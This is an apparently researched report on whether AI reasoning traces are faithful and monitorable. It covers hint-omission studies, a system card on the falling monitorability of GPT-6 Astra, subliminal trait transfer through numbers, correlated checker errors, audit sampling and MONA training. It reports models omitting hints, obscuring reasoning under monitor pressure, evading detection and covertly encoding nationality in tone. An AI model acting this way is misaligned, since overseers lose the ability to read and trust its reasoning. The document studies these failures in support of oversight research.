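Hint tests measure whether a model tends to write down its reasoning more than whether it needs to, because a model can adopt a suggested answer without working anything out. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated these tests on reasoning models and found that the models often used a hint without mentioning it.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, got a similar result but disputed what it means. They gave three small open models hints, such as that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning failed to mention it at least 80 per cent of the time. They argued that every explanation leaves things out, and that one that omits the hint may still describe other reasoning the model used. In many of their settings, the written reasoning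 did affect the answer, since replacing it with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of the cases counted as unfaithful for omitting the hint.

They also sampled each model's reasoning 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of k samples would mention the hint. For one model given the professor's hint, that chance was almost 90 per cent with 16 samples. Extra samples hardly raised the chance for hints given in the question's formatting.

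This is a fair criticism of treating the omission of a hint as proof that the whole trace is invented. It is less reassuring for oversight, because someone monitoring a model normally reads only the trace that led to the action, and it doesn't help them that another sample would have mentioned the hint.

More recent reasoning models seem to disclose more, at least in their reasoning, which users often don't see. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases where one of 12 open reasoning models followed a misleading hint. In 11.8 per cent of them, the model didn't mention the hint in either its reasoning or its answer. Someone who read only the answers would have missed more than half of the cases. The share of cases in which the reasoning and the answer diverged ranged from 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash. These figures can't be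 compared directly with the 80 per cent above, because the models, questions and hints were different.

A model's later explanation of its reasoning is a poor substitute for the reasoning itself. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So (2026)*, researchers inserted sentences into models' reasoning, such as one about avoiding Lincoln as an answer. The insertions changed the answers, but the models seldom mentioned the inserted thought when explaining those answers, and almost never when it was blatantly objectionable. In these cases, the written steps affected the answers, and the later explanations were unfaithful.

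### Training that changes what the steps reveal

Korbak and colleagues saw an advantage in rewarding only a model's results, not its reasoning. This training discourages the model from revealing bad intentions in its outputs, but discourages it less from revealing them in its reasoning. Monitors have found models writing phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning before exploiting a flaw in a test.

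Penalising such a phrase may remove the evidence of the behaviour without stopping it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2025 that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can lead it to obscure that reasoning. Some developers therefore withhold the reasoning from whatever grades the model.

This is a problem for process supervision, because a model can earn a reward for good steps without using them to reach its answer. Uesato and colleagues compared process and outcome feedback, but they measured whether the steps were correct, not whether they had produced the answer. Korbak and colleagues still thought process supervision might make models reason more safely and help with tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. They accepted that a developer could reasonably trade a small loss of monitorability for a large gain in alignment.

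They listed other pressures that need no deliberate penalty:

- Longer training on results alone may let the reasoning drift away from readable English, as happened to some extent with DeepSeek's R1-Zero.
- Rewarding attractive final answers may also change the reasoning, because the same network writes both.
- A penalty on length may lead the model to skip steps that a reader needs.
- New architectures may let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it.

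Training may also repair some of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) added a training stage that increases the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, which measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about what the model will do. In three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less informative, this recovered most or all of the lost monitorability. It also improved monitors' predictions of unsafe behaviour in models that had not been altered in this way. The method still optimises the reasoning directly, so it needs testing on models with stronger incentives to hide information.

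### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

The measurements available in 2025 were fairly encouraging. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate chains of thought for legibility, whether a person can follow them, and coverage, whether they contain all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored highly on difficult problems. The paper presents these ratings as a measure of ordinary behaviour, not of what a model would do if it were trying to avoid detection.

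OpenAI's Guan and colleagues built a broader set of tests in the same year. In each test, a model does a task and a monitor answers a question about what the model did. The monitor may have to determine whether a planted hint affected the answer, which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether the model cheated on a programming task. The score combines how often the monitor detects a behavior when it is present with how often it correctly reports that the behavior is absent. Monitors generally did better when the model wrote more reasoning, and much better when they could see the reasoning than when they saw only the model's actions.

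On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its new model GPT-6 Astra stated that monitorability had decreased relative to the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results of the tests by Guan and colleagues:

| What the monitor saw | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| The reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
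| The actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. In two sets of tests, one about destructive actions and one about patients' opinions in health questions, Astra was still harder to monitor when the researchers compared reasoning of equal length. In these tests, a planted change shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Turpin and colleagues described the same pattern in much weaker models three years earlier.

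The system card also reports that Astra can do far more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of task it can do this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument from necessity, which applies only to tasks that the model can't do without writing. Xin's models could not follow four swaps without writing, but none had more than 14 billion parameters.

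Astra also has more control over how it writes its reasoning. It followed users' instructions about this, such as to use only lowercase letters, in 60.9 per cent of cases with medium-length reasoning, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. A model with this ability could in principle control what a monitor reads, and Astra sometimes avoided detection in tests where OpenAI instructed it to. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside ordinary, unrelated text. If that is right, the need to write out its reasoning on harder tasks still limits what Astra can hide.

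It is uncertain why control over the reasoning increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI was fairly confident that its grading had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and quite confident that architecture changes did not explain the increase. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which send information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation before each written token. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further.

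OpenAI released Astra partly because its other tests indicated better behaviour. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged Astra for serious misalignment 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. Because Astra is harder to monitor, some of the difference could be cases that the monitor missed. The company said it would not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond an unspecified limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It is also investigating methods that examine a model's internal activity instead of its written steps.

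## What do traces pass on from the model that wrote them?

A trace that leaves out part of its writer's reasoning can still change a model that trains on it. The new model may copy how the writer organises steps and repeat the writer's mistakes. Under some conditions, it also acquires a preference that no reader could find in the text.

### Habits that a reader can see

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 192,709 traces from 18 models with 54 recordings of people thinking aloud. Sixteen open text models wrote almost 170,000 of the traces, and the rest came from audio and image problems.

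The researchers listed 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, including breaking a problem into parts, working backwards from the goal, and self-awareness, their term for assessing what one knows. GPT-4.1 marked the passages in each model trace where an element appeared. Two people separately scored each human trace for every element as absent, partly present or present, and the researchers used these scores to refine GPT-4.1's instructions.

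Models relied heavily on reasoning forward from known facts, step by step. They used a narrower range of elements on open-ended problems, such as dilemmas, although a wider range was associated with success on those problems. Success is a weak measure here because, for problems without a known answer, GPT-4o judged each response against one by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The association may partly reflect those two models' biases.

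The direct comparison with people uses only 30 traces that annotators scored by hand. Self-awareness was strongly present in 49 per cent of the human traces and 19 per cent of the model traces. For abstraction (generalising from specific cases), the figures were 54 and 36 per cent. Models worked backwards from the goal more often than people did.

One problem involved covering a chessboard with dominoes after removing two opposite corners. A participant saw that this is impossible because both missing squares have the same colour, while every domino covers one square of each colour. The participant's explanation took 166 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 used 7,632 tokens and at first wrongly claimed that the squares along the diagonal alternate in colour. On a question about healthcare reform, the person used more tokens than R1 (2,071 compared with 747).

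Only 18 people took part, all educated adults, and Kargupta and colleagues offered the participants' traces as illustrations rather than a benchmark. The participants spoke aloud and could search the web, which may explain some of the differences.

The study also doesn't show what causes the models' habits. Training on text one token at a time and rewarding correct answers could both favour sequential reasoning. The researchers say that finding the cause would require a systematic comparison of architectures and training methods. Their figures suggest, however, that students don't simply copy a teacher's whole repertoire. On average, an element appeared in 46 per cent of R1's traces, but in only 32 to 36 per cent of those from six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. The smaller models' size may explain this difference.

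Self-training could also change which habits one model passes on to the next. On algorithmic problems, traces that contained self-awareness or backtracking were less likely to reach the right answer. These elements may not have caused the failures, since they are probably more common on hard problems. But a filter that keeps only traces with correct answers would still discard a larger share of the traces that contain them, so the next model would be trained on fewer examples of self-questioning.

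Models can reason in other ways when prompted to. Kargupta and colleagues turned the sequences of elements common in successful traces into instructions and tried them on 15 models. Accuracy on case-analysis problems rose by an average of 27 per cent from its starting level. Several weaker models got worse on other problems, and every model's accuracy on design problems fell to zero.

### Why three checkers may be little better than one

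A model that checks its own subanswers, even in a separate call, is likely to repeat the mistakes it made when writing them. If its estimate of the frog's volume is 1,000 cubic millimetres instead of 100, it will probably give that figure and then approve it.

The cost of such dependence is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let e be the chance that one checker accepts a flawed step, and let three checkers examine each step. With probability ρ they all reach the same verdict, as if they were one checker. Otherwise they judge independently. In this model, ρ is also the correlation between any two checkers' errors, and

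chance that all three accept a flawed step = ρe + (1 − ρ)e³

With e = 0.2, one checker accepts 200 of every 1,000 flawed steps. The table gives the number that three checkers let through.

| Correlation ρ | All three must accept | Two of three must accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 104 |
| 0.3 | 66 | 133 |
| 0.6 | 123 | 162 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 |

When all three checkers must approve a step, even checkers whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 let through eight times as many flawed steps as independent checkers would. At a correlation of 0.6, the two extra checkers catch only 77 of the 200 flawed steps that a single checker would miss.

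Using models from different companies does not remove the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The average was about 60 per cent among 71 models on one leaderboard, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies with different architectures.

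The random baseline makes these results look somewhat worse than they are. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people who fail a question would also tend to choose the same one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models with people, although on forecasts rather than exam questions. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research.

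A majority vote among models can score lower than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4 per cent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but their majority vote scored 84.3 per cent and the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. The vote scored lower because models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

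Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models, as a project with no human answers might do. The judge model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it had made the same ones. It also underrated models that were more accurate. A developer who filtered traces with such a key would keep the shared mistakes and throw away some of the traces that could correct them.

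### A preference that passes through numbers

A wrong volume for the frog at least appears in the trace, where someone with better information could notice it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass between models through data that has nothing to do with it. *Nature* published the research in 2026. Their best-known experiment works as follows:

1. The researchers give a model a system prompt telling it that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
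2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. A program discards every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student on what remains. The student is a copy of the original model and never sees the prompt about owls.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal in many different ways. For comparison, they train another student on numbers from a model without the prompt.

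*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students of the owl-preferring teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did.

Cloud and colleagues also used a misaligned teacher, which they had fine-tuned to behave harmfully in general. Its students became misaligned after training on its number sequences, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same outcome for students trained on such a teacher's chains of thought. The chain-of-thought result is the most important of the original results for decomposition traces, because the students learned from worked solutions to mathematics problems, which developers collect for self-training.

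Gisler and colleagues tested whether the effect also occurs in ordinary prose. A teacher model prompted to love dolphins paraphrased sentences about unrelated subjects, and another model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. A student trained on the paraphrases had a preference for dolphins 19 points higher than a student of a neutral teacher, and the increase was 18 points even when the sentences insulted dolphins. But of the five animals tested, the effect was strong only for dolphins and eagles, and it was not statistically significant for owls.

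*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports equally uneven results from a replication with open models. In its number experiment, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control student. But Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that loved those animals. Another model, Ministral, showed almost no effect for any trait.

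They also trained a simple classifier to tell a teacher's numbers from the control numbers. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. A more powerful method might do better, but a person reading the numbers would be very unlikely to tell them apart.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how this can happen. According to the summary in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the data is about.

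The central idea takes only a few lines if the student learns by reducing its squared distance from the teacher's outputs. Let both models start from the weights θ₀, and let Δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. The matrix J describes how the outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in the weights, so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step of size η then changes the student's weights by

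u = ηJᵀJΔ

The component of this change in the teacher's direction has the same sign as

Δ · u = η‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher unless Δ makes no difference to the outputs on those inputs. The inputs can be numbers, code or mathematics problems. If the student starts from different weights, its J no longer matches the teacher's, and the product can have either sign.

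*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem describes only the first step near the shared starting point, and later steps could move the student in another direction. Even if the student's weights move closer to the teacher's, a particular trait may not become strong enough to show in the student's behaviour.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines the later training steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The researchers trained a teacher on digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student recognised 55 per cent of real digits, although it had never trained on one. In 78 per cent of the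 steps, its updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. When the researchers removed that part of each update, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, which is chance level.

### What the student learns, and when it doesn't

In language models, much of the effect seems to come from a single change to the model's internal activity. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts approximately like a steering vector, a fixed set of values added to the network's activations. A student trained on numbers generated by the prompted teacher learns a similar vector. Undoing the student's change in that vector's direction removed more than half of the new preference. Traits that a steering vector could not produce in the original model did not transfer.

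This explanation also accounts for the failures between unrelated models. A vector that represents cats in one network affects which numbers it generates in a way specific to that network, so those numbers need not be linked to cats in another network.

Steering vectors do not explain everything that students learn, as Blank and colleagues acknowledge. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training on unrelated data raised students' accuracy at counting letters from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, while the best steering vector reached only 48.8 per cent. A student also partly learned a hidden rule to answer in French when the prompt contains a woman's name.

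The most serious limit on transfer is the student's training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The rank of these matrices sets how complex a change they can make. Preferences transferred best at intermediate ranks and not at all when the researchers trained every weight (full fine-tuning). Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer of preferences with full fine-tuning in three models.

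The effect also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained at rank 32 named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13 per cent when tested without one. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile and unreliable way for traits to spread.

That is good evidence against treating every set of model-written traces as contaminated. It doesn't settle the question for commercial models, because OpenAI has not disclosed how its fine-tuning service trained the models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably. The theorem doesn't depend on LoRA, so full fine-tuning may only weaken the signal, not eliminate it.

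Having the student write its own text does not necessarily prevent it from picking up the teacher's traits. Askin and colleagues had students answer harmless questions themselves, while a misaligned teacher supplied only the probability it would have given each token. Misalignment transferred more strongly than when students copied the teacher's answers. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can sometimes reach a student even through a judge's scores. A developer who replaces human judges with a model may therefore pass on that model's traits without training on any text it wrote.

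### What this means for inspecting traces

Neither an outcome filter nor a careful reader can rule out this kind of transfer, because the signal may lie in the teacher's choice among equally good wordings. In the reward-hacking experiment with honest solutions, the reasoning at least mentioned the tests, so someone looking for that problem could have found it.

It is more useful to know which model wrote the traces and to test that model directly, as Gisler and colleagues suggest. Using a teacher built from a different original model than the student should also reduce the risk. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that subliminal learning did not occur between models built from different originals, which is reassuring about the Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning. However, Gisler and colleagues call the evidence on transfer between different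 models mixed, because some apparent cases involved text that still hinted at the trait.

Self-training offers no such separation. STaR trains from the original model in every round, so teacher and student share their starting weights. If the previous model had acquired an unwanted trait, its traces could in principle pass that trait to the next one, even though training restarts from the original model. None of these experiments tested this in a STaR loop.

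Testing the teacher works only if the developer knows which trait to look for. Egan and colleagues propose a way to find an unknown one. One teacher writes datasets for several different tasks, and they fine-tune the same base model separately on each. The skills needed vary from task to task, but a hidden preference should change the weights in much the same way every time. Their method searches for the most consistent change and exaggerates it so that a person can see how it affects the model's behaviour. It recovered animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B without any information about which animal to expect. It will miss a trait that some datasets pass on much more strongly than others, and it returns a candidate even when there is no trait to find.

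A single test at the end of training can also miss a trait that was stronger earlier. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) followed students during training, including some that learned from chains of thought, and found that a trait often rose sharply and then receded.

Human-written traces avoid this route because a person shares no weights with the student. This holds only if people wrote the traces themselves rather than accepting a model's default reply, as ICE's augmented mode allows.

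Human traces have faults too. A model trained on them can learn to be as credulous as Ought's film-review judges or as careless as some of the human explanations in the STaR comparison. Readers may also miss a bias in human reasoning because they share it. But different people make somewhat different mistakes, so traces from many people give a student model more varied evidence than thousands of traces from one model.

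### Training on model output again and again

Variety in the traces matters more when each new model trains on traces from the previous one. "Model collapse" is the gradual degradation of models trained this way over many generations, whereas subliminal learning needs only one generation.

Rare strategies are especially easy to lose. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's traces begin by checking whether a problem has a solution at all. A random sample of 200 traces has about a 13 per cent chance of containing none of these. If the next model learns only from that sample, it may never use the strategy, and in that case its own traces won't contain the strategy for later models to learn.

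This conclusion depends on each generation training only on the previous one's output. A developer can keep the strategy available by including a set of human traces in every round. Filtering against known answers also changes the process, because the answers add information that did not come from the model, but a filter can't restore a strategy the model has stopped using. ReST-EM, which used such a filter, was still improving slightly on mathematics in its third round, but three rounds are too few to show that a much longer series would be safe.

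## What checks can stand in for the missing human demonstrations?

Developers who have no human traces to mix in can still have people check model-written traces. No check restores all five properties that human authorship was supposed to provide (endorsement, a human objective, isolation, no selection by result, and outside origin), and some checks interfere with others.

### Labelling the steps

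Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people judge a model's solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. The work at OpenAI went as follows:

1. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions with one step per line. The researchers had taught it this layout by fine-tuning it on its own solutions that reached the correct answer.
2. Labellers marked each step as positive (correct and a move towards the solution), neutral (correct but no progress) or negative (wrong or unreasonable). They stopped at the first negative step.
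3. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these labels. It scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that its individual steps were correct.
4. They then mostly gave labellers solutions that the reward model rated highly but whose final answers were wrong, since it had probably misjudged at least one step in each. They retrained it between rounds, of which there were ten.

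The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Before the main phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75 per cent of 30 test questions. The researchers used further test questions during the work to identify labellers whose standards had slipped.

The researchers tested the reward model by having it choose one of many solutions to each problem. It chose a solution with the correct answer for 78.2 per cent of 500 MATH problems held back from training. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it did so 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3 per cent for picking the most common answer.

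Those two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the comparison isn't quite fair. A fairer one needed far more labels than people could supply, so the researchers used the large reward model to label solutions for training smaller ones. Step labels again produced better reward models than answer labels did, at every dataset size. This setup resembles the 2018 human predictor, except that the model replaces a person who judges steps rather than one who writes them.

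In PRM800K, people judged each model-written step up to the first mistake. This directly restores human endorsement of the steps and provides a check from outside the model. Selection by result remains, because the model learned how to lay out its steps from solutions with correct answers. The labellers also knew the correct final answer, which may have made steps that led towards it look better. The dataset required 800,000 judgments in a single subject where the answers were already known.

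The 78.2 per cent figure measures how many answers were correct, not whether the traces were sound. Lightman and colleagues also did not train the model that wrote the solutions to score well with the reward model. Their results therefore show that the labels help to choose among solutions, but not how reliable the labels would be once a model had learned what the reward model scores highly.

### Labels without people

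Math-Shepherd (Peiyi Wang and colleagues, 2024) labels solution steps automatically. It cuts a solution off after a given step, has a model finish it several times, and scores the step by the fraction of attempts that reach the correct answer. If six of eight attempts at the frog problem arrive at 100 million cells, the step scores 0.75.

Scoring a step by how often the model reaches the correct answer from it requires only an answer key, but this still filters by outcome, just on part of a trace. A wrong step scores well if the model usually recovers from it, and a correct step scores badly if the model is too weak to continue. Human demonstrations had a person's endorsement and were not selected by result, and this method restores neither property.

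Verifiers trained on such labels are also poor at finding mistakes. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) tested one on ProcessBench as the baseline for a rival method, which did better. The verifier scored 35.2 out of 100 on school mathematics and about 18 on the two hardest sets. The score combines how often a verifier finds the first wrong step with how often it passes a solution with no errors.

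Formal tools give stronger guarantees, but for fewer kinds of problems. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) uses the Z3 solver to check whether each step of a logic problem follows from its premises. For school mathematics, a language model first writes a formal version of the problem for Isabelle, a proof checker. Formal checking restores a kind of human endorsement, because people accept the rules of logic even if nobody reads the step. But a proof checker can't verify that the formal statement matches the original question.

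For tasks outside mathematics, developers increasingly use a general language model as the judge. On two tests of AI agents, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) found that success rates rose steadily as the judge chose from more candidate actions at each step, up to nine. This is useful evidence that a judge can choose actions that work, but weaker evidence that it can find a bad step. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that recognising a good answer and locating an error are different abilities. The same paper also warns that a test is circular if the same family of judges supplies the reward and grades the finished model.

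Another problem is that a model trained against a learned verifier can learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that step verifiers bring back the opportunities for gaming that developers had removed by rewarding only checkable answers. *VeriGate* (2026) restricts when a verifier can influence training, but concedes that consistent biases can still affect it.

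*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) suggests that a verifier does more harm by being too lenient than by being too strict. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to apply permission rules, a task where a program can check the reasons exactly. The model learned to exploit verifiers that were too lenient, while verifiers that were too strict only weakened the training signal. A verifier's overall accuracy did not predict which of these would happen, but its errors on a prepared grid of test cases did. The researchers recommend running such a test before training and choosing the stricter verifier if in doubt. Their main measurements covered only one small model and one family of tasks, so the advice needs testing on other models and tasks.

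### Auditing a random sample

People can also read a small random sample of the finished traces. Suppose a share p of the traces are flawed and an auditor reads n of them. The chance that she sees no flawed trace is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a flaw rate of 1 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be at most 5 per cent when p is 0.01:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

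She therefore has to read 299 traces and find no flaws. To allow for one flawed trace, she has to plan to read 473.

This assumes she notices every flaw. If she notices only a fraction d of them, she sees flaws at the rate pd, and the condition becomes (1 − 0.01d)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

| Share of flaws the auditor notices | Clean traces needed |
|---|---|
| All | 299 |
| Three quarters | 398 |
| Half | 598 |
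| One in ten | 2,995 |
| None | No number is enough |

The number of traces to audit hardly depends on the size of the dataset, so auditing even a large dataset takes little work. PRM800K has about 11 labels per solution, so 299 solutions of that length would take about 3,200 judgments instead of 800,000. Longer traces take more time to check. If an expert needs 20 minutes for each, 299 take about 100 hours.

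A set of 800,000 traces, the size of the one DeepSeek used for R1, can contain almost 8,000 flawed traces even if the flaw rate is below 1 per cent. A small sample is also likely to miss rare flaws. If one trace in 10,000 teaches a model to cheat in a particular situation, the set contains 80 such traces, but a sample of 299 has only about a 3 per cent chance of including any of them. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take a sample of about 30,000.

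Deliberately hidden flaws are worse, because the calculation uses the same d for every flaw. An auditor may notice half of the arithmetic mistakes but none of the steps a model has written to get past her. In subliminal learning, the text contains nothing she could notice. Developers can estimate d by planting known flaws in the sample, much as Lightman and colleagues used test questions to check their labellers, but only for the kinds of flaw they have thought of.

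Real audits are often smaller. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a language model to label the steps of a system that searches for information before it answers. The researchers checked 50 of the system's traces by hand and agreed with the labels 84 per cent of the time. Even if an audit of 50 traces finds no flaws, the true flaw rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent.

They also had a stronger model repeat the check, and agreement varied greatly with the kind of step. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, it was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. The researchers attributed the last figure to how subjective it is to judge whether a thought adds anything useful, and reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit. The low agreement is still a bad sign for checking decompositions, because judging whether a subquestion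 is worth asking is similarly subjective.

An audit estimates how much of a dataset people would endorse. It does not change the traces or where they come from, and it has no effect on isolation. The estimate applies only to the dataset the auditor sampled, so a developer who repeatedly trains a model on its own traces needs a new audit for each round.

### Approving a step before its result is known

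Byrnes discussed a proposal to reward an AI for what auditors think of its plans and never for what happens afterwards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this into a training method at Google DeepMind and tested it. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose the action at step i that maximises the expected value of

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

where r is the reward at each step and T is the last step. (Developers often give later rewards less weight.) MONA instead maximises

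rᵢ + Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer at the time.

One of their experiments is close to a decomposition with two workspaces. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decides whether to grant the loan, seeing only the rewritten text. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers made up the applications so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A model could therefore get a higher reward by conveying nationality in a way the monitor didn't detect.

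Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to do this. The monitor found almost nothing, but the model scored higher than it could have without information about nationality, and its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. In one example, a teacher earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. The summary presented her low debt-to-income ratio favorably when she was Welsh, but emphasized how little money she had left when she was English, and the model could use that tone to reject her.

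Under MONA, the model reached about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference. MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning gave exactly the same rewards, but MONA did not let the reward for the loan decision affect how the model learned to write the summary, so the model gained nothing by hinting at nationality there. The monitor contributed little. When the researchers accidentally reversed its reward, so that the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning still hid the information in the tone.

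The second worker saw only the written message, but the message still carried the forbidden information. Ought's isolated workspaces therefore offer less protection if developers train the workers together on the final result.

The protection disappeared when the approval depended on results. In a variant, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the outcome as the approval for the summary. The model again learned to signal nationality through its tone. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out automatic step labels like Math-Shepherd's, which come from continuing the solution from each step and checking the outcome.

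In the loan experiment, the model trained with MONA lost only reward that nobody wanted it to earn. In another experiment, the model wrote its own tests for a program and then the program. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on the researchers' hidden tests, because ordinary training had taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass. MONA sacrifices useful performance when a strategy is good but the overseer can't see why. For example, AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol at first looked like a blunder to experts, and a system trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. In January 2025, the researchers thought that the systems available then probably did not need MONA.

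MONA selects steps by the overseer's judgment instead of by later results, which restores the human objective if the overseer is a person. It also allows an AI overseer, in which case no person has to endorse anything. A person or a model of a person must judge every step in training, and the steps must be small enough to judge accurately. The method does not help with a single bad step that looks good. The researchers prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action.

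### Keeping the reasoning out of the reward

Another option is to reward only what comes after the reasoning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, gives early guidelines for the safety of frontier training runs. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one of them is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, not to later use of the model, and also recommend that people review training data by hand.

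OpenAI has not always kept to this rule. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that some graders had access to recent OpenAI models' reasoning during training. OpenAI investigated whether this had made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood mostly agreed with its analysis.

Baker and colleagues found that a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning learns to obscure that reasoning. The rule is meant to avoid this, so that if a model admits in its reasoning that it made up a figure, an auditor can still find the admission.

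The rule takes almost no human effort, but it restores none of the five properties. Nobody has endorsed the steps, and the model may still learn entirely from results. The rule protects evidence about the steps, which someone then has to read.

The rule also conflicts with step labels, because a verifier that rewards each step of the reasoning breaks it. STaR's outcome filter satisfies the rule. Developers can avoid the conflict by using a step verifier only to choose among finished solutions, as Lightman and colleagues did. They can also have the model write its subquestions and answers separately from its private reasoning, and grade only what it writes there. Byrnes's objection applies again to this second approach, because the judge can't see the thinking that produced each subquestion.

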